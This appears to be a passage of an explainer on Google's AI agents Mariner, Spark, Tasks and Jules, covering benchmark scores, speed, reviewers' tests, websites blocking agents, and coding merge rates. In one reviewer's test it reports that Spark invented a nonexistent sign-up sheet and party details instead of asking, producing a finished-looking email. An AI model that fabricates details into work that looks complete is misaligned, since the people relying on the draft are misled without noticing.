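Google published one measure of Mariner's accuracy, a score of 83.5% on the WebVoyager test, which Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu reported in the December 2024 announcement. WebVoyager has 643 tasks, such as finding a recipe or looking up a flight, on 15 well-known websites. An agent gets credit only for completing the whole task. Google called the score state of the art, but it meant that Mariner failed about one task in six, which fits Woodward's "sometimes". An agent that got 98% of its steps right would score about the same if each task took nine steps.

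Most WebVoyager tasks end with an answer rather than a purchase, so the score is weak evidence about errands where a mistake costs money. The score also doesn't measure how long the agent took, and according to Woodward, slowness was the worse of Mariner's two problems.

OpenAI soon reported a higher score, 87% in January 2025, for the model behind Operator, its browser agent. The earlier score is now mainly of historical interest, since Tasks runs on a much later model and does things WebVoyager never tested, such as phoning a garage.

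### Is speed still a problem?

Speed limited agents in May 2026, according to Silicon Valley Girl (2026), a newsletter whose author interviewed Woodward at Google's I/O conference. She wrote that most AI tools produce 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, which feels quick in a chat, but a ten-step job takes several minutes, and people get annoyed and do it themselves. At 1,500 tokens a second the same job would take seconds, and she reported that Google had already reached this speed internally.

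Those explanations are hers, not quotations from Woodward. Video Highlight's *Head of Gemini*, an automated summary of the interview, does list faster processing of multi-step jobs among the coming changes they discussed.

A job that needs 15,000 tokens would take 200 seconds at 75 tokens a second and 10 seconds at 1,500. These figures include only the time the model spends generating tokens. Websites still have to load, and a faster model won't shorten the time an agent spends on hold with a dealership. Speed also matters less when an agent works in the background, because a user who has put the phone away may not care whether the job takes ten seconds or three minutes.

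The newsletter goes further and blames slowness for making agents feel unreliable, which seems too optimistic. An agent that gets one job in three wrong would still fail as often if it only ran faster. Speed could help indirectly, by giving the model time to check its work.

Woodward was still warning about accuracy in November 2026. In a post summarised by Newsroom America, he wrote that Google had tested Tasks extensively, but said of its mistakes that "we haven't eliminated all of them". That sounds better than "sometimes", but without an error rate nobody can tell how much better. He asked users to report problems with a thumbs-down.

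### From call centres to family errands

In 2025, Woodward expected agents to be useful first for tedious work, mostly within companies, for example in call centres and sales teams. He was unsure about consumer uses and asked his interviewers whether they had found one they liked.

He would not predict when computer use would be good enough for such work. He pointed out that the leading labs were revising their models every month or two, and he was "banking on" four to seven revisions that year. That was too many if he meant numbered generations, since Google's were Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, but much more likely to be right if he meant every update. Either way, he was right that the models would keep changing quickly.

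His own examples in 2026 were mostly domestic. At I/O in May he showed Spark helping to plan a block party, inviting a new neighbour and listing what his children needed for the end of the school year. In November he wrote about his minivan and his electricity bill. The shift may reflect his new job running a consumer app rather than a change of mind, since waiting on hold for a garage is as tedious as updating a sales database.

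Woodward had not given up on office work either. Spark's first task on stage was an email to a team at Google about the previous week's product launches. He told Silicon Valley Girl that Google used to give management training only to people managers, but "now we think everyone needs it", because everyone on his team was managing agents.

The way the agent worked changed more. Mariner had to navigate websites by clicking. Google made progress on Woodward's technical problem partly by avoiding it. Tasks gets much of its information directly from Google's own services and can phone a business, so many errands don't require it to place a pointer.

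It has not avoided it everywhere. Moon (2026), in *Google boosts Gemini's ability to do 'repetitive tasks' on its Mac app*, reported that Gemini can now operate a Mac to fill in forms and list items on eBay, the kind of chores Mariner's testers wanted to hand over.

### What happened when reviewers tried the agents

The most useful test of Spark came from Peters (2026), a reporter at The Verge, who repeated Woodward's stage demonstrations with his own family's data in *Gemini's new AI agent is about as good as Google's demo*. He first asked for an email to his wife giving their average monthly grocery spending, without giving her name or saying where the budget was. Spark found her address and the right spreadsheet, averaged the totals and drafted the email, with a sign-off the couple use only with each other. Peters was amazed, though the average may have been slightly low because it included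 May, which wasn't over yet.

Spark planned the block party badly. It made up a table of who was bringing what, using Peters's friends and relatives, and drafted an email that mentioned a nonexistent sign-up sheet. It also produced an ugly slide deck about city permits. When Peters asked for the missing sheet, Spark created it and added the link to the email.

For the last demonstration, he combined three jobs in one request, and Spark finished in about four minutes:

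- It put monthly reminders of his wife's birthday in his calendar on the correct days, in a shade close to the hot pink he wanted.
- It drafted an email to his family about a television episode, but linked to a trailer and left out his wife.
- It wrote a checklist for getting their toddler ready for preschool, but could not share the document with her.

Spark did best when the answer was already in Peters's files and worst when it had to fill gaps, because it invented details instead of asking. None of these mistakes involved a misplaced click. An invented sign-up sheet is harder to spot than a failed click because the email looks finished. Peters caught the invented sheet because he read the draft, which Spark had not sent.

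He was constantly watching the agent or checking its notifications, and asked what good an assistant is if you have to micromanage it. He could have done all the tasks himself, only more slowly, and did not think Spark alone justified the $99.99 plan. His colleague at The Verge was more impressed. *Gemini Spark is the most impressive and terrifying AI experience I've had* contrasts Spark with earlier AI trip planners, which were good only for the most obvious sights.

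By November, reports were more positive. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) described regularly using Tasks to answer emails, edit spreadsheets, watch for expected messages and chase slow customer support staff. He wrote that it worked "absolutely perfectly" with Google's own services.

Singh mainly tested a related feature that operates other companies' apps on an Android phone by tapping and scrolling. He asked for ride options to the airport, and Gemini checked Uber, listed the prices and confirmed that they included no surge charge. It also used two Indian delivery services, adding groceries to an order on Blinkit and repeating an old coffee order on Zomato, though both tasks took some back-and-forth. He had to approve Gemini's access to each app and make the final payment himself.

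With other companies' apps, Singh found it surprisingly less frustrating when the agent tapped the screen than when it connected directly to the app. So by late 2026, pointer placement had improved enough for at least the ordinary phone errands he tried.

These are a few people's experiences, and reviewers tend to choose tasks that make a good story. Google gave Peters free access, and he tested Spark on an older model than the one behind the free version of Tasks. Their reports are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make, but not of how often they make them.

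### Websites that stop agents

An agent can operate a web page without error and still fail if the website blocks it. Many sites use puzzles and traffic checks to keep out automated programs that send spam, copy prices or buy up tickets. An agent shopping for a real customer can look much like these programs. A shop may also prefer human visitors because they see its adverts and sometimes buy things they hadn't planned to.

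The choice of browser probably matters. According to Google, Spark can work through the user's own Chrome on a desktop computer, where it can reach sites the user is already signed in to, or through a separate remote browser. A shop is more likely to recognise a customer using their own Chrome than the remote browser, which may look like an unknown visitor connecting from a data centre.

Rijo asks whether websites will let Gemini finish the job. When Gemini leaves the final click to the user, the reason may be that the site blocks agents or that its checkout is too awkward for them to use. Better models can solve only the checkout problem.

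Woodward acknowledged in his November post that Google needs other companies' cooperation to get past blocks. Newsroom America reports that Google is working with major websites and security providers to help the web adapt to personal assistants. Google also plans to add to Gemini the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard that lets agents and shops exchange order details directly. According to Rijo, more than a billion people use the Gemini app each month. That gives shops a good reason to cooperate, though some may dislike how much bargaining power it gives Google.

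### Coding

Woodward was much more confident about AI coding. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he called it underhyped, even with all the hype it already had. He was thinking of models that could write code and find and fix their own errors, which would speed up the development of everything else. He said AI wrote 25% of Google's code at the time.

Woodward wanted to open programming to people who had never written code and to make trained programmers 10 to 100 times as productive. His evidence for the first goal was an app he made one weekend with his fourth-grade son to keep track of household chores. It took 28 minutes and cost 45 cents to make, and the family used it every day.

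He made that remark while praising an agent from another company, Replit. Woodward has said little in public about Jules by name. Jules did not come up in the interview, even when the interviewer asked whether Labs was working on coding, though Google had already announced it. Korevec did most of the public speaking about Jules. She announced the beta, and in October 2025 *New ways to build with Jules, our AI coding agent* (Korevec, 2025) introduced a command-line version and a way to build Jules into other software.

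Simon Willison tried Jules from his phone as the beta opened in May 2025. He pasted in a discussion of a feature he wanted and gave no other instructions. In his write-up, *Jules*, he said the result seemed at a glance to cover most of the requirements, but the tests were not passing. He had not reviewed it fully.

Later that year he counted how many pull requests from Jules and three rivals developers had merged, meaning accepted into their projects. Willison (2025), in *6 posts tagged "jules"*, gives these figures for 1 October 2025:

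| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex Cloud | 1,900,000 | 1,600,000 | 84.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 247,000 | 152,000 | 61.5% |
| Claude Code | 146,000 | 123,000 | 84.2% |
| Google Jules | 35,400 | 27,800 | 78.5% |

Nearly four in five of Jules's pull requests had been accepted, so many developers clearly found its work usable. But in the same table, Jules had less than a fiftieth of Codex Cloud's total. Willison warned that the method greatly undercounts Claude Code, whose users mostly work in ways that leave no identifiable pull request.

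Merging is a weak measure of quality, however. The owner of a hobby project can merge a change without reading it, and a bug may show up months later. A developer may also fix the agent's code before accepting it. Jobs that Jules failed, or that the developer threw away before opening a pull request, aren't counted. The comparison between agents is even less reliable, because one agent may get easier jobs than another or open its pull requests at an earlier stage.

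The count also doesn't measure time saved, so it cannot support a claim of 10 or 100 times the productivity. Korevec described part of the difficulty in a talk about her broken dishwasher. Her husband had offered to wash the dishes, but she still had to remind him every evening. AI Engineer, which ran the 2025 conference where she spoke, compares this to using agents like Jules, where a developer still has to notice what needs doing, start the agent, follow its progress and decide when to come back.

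If writing code takes half of a programmer's week and an agent does all of it instantly, the programmer becomes only twice as productive. A tenfold gain would require agents to do nine-tenths of the work, including much of the planning and checking.
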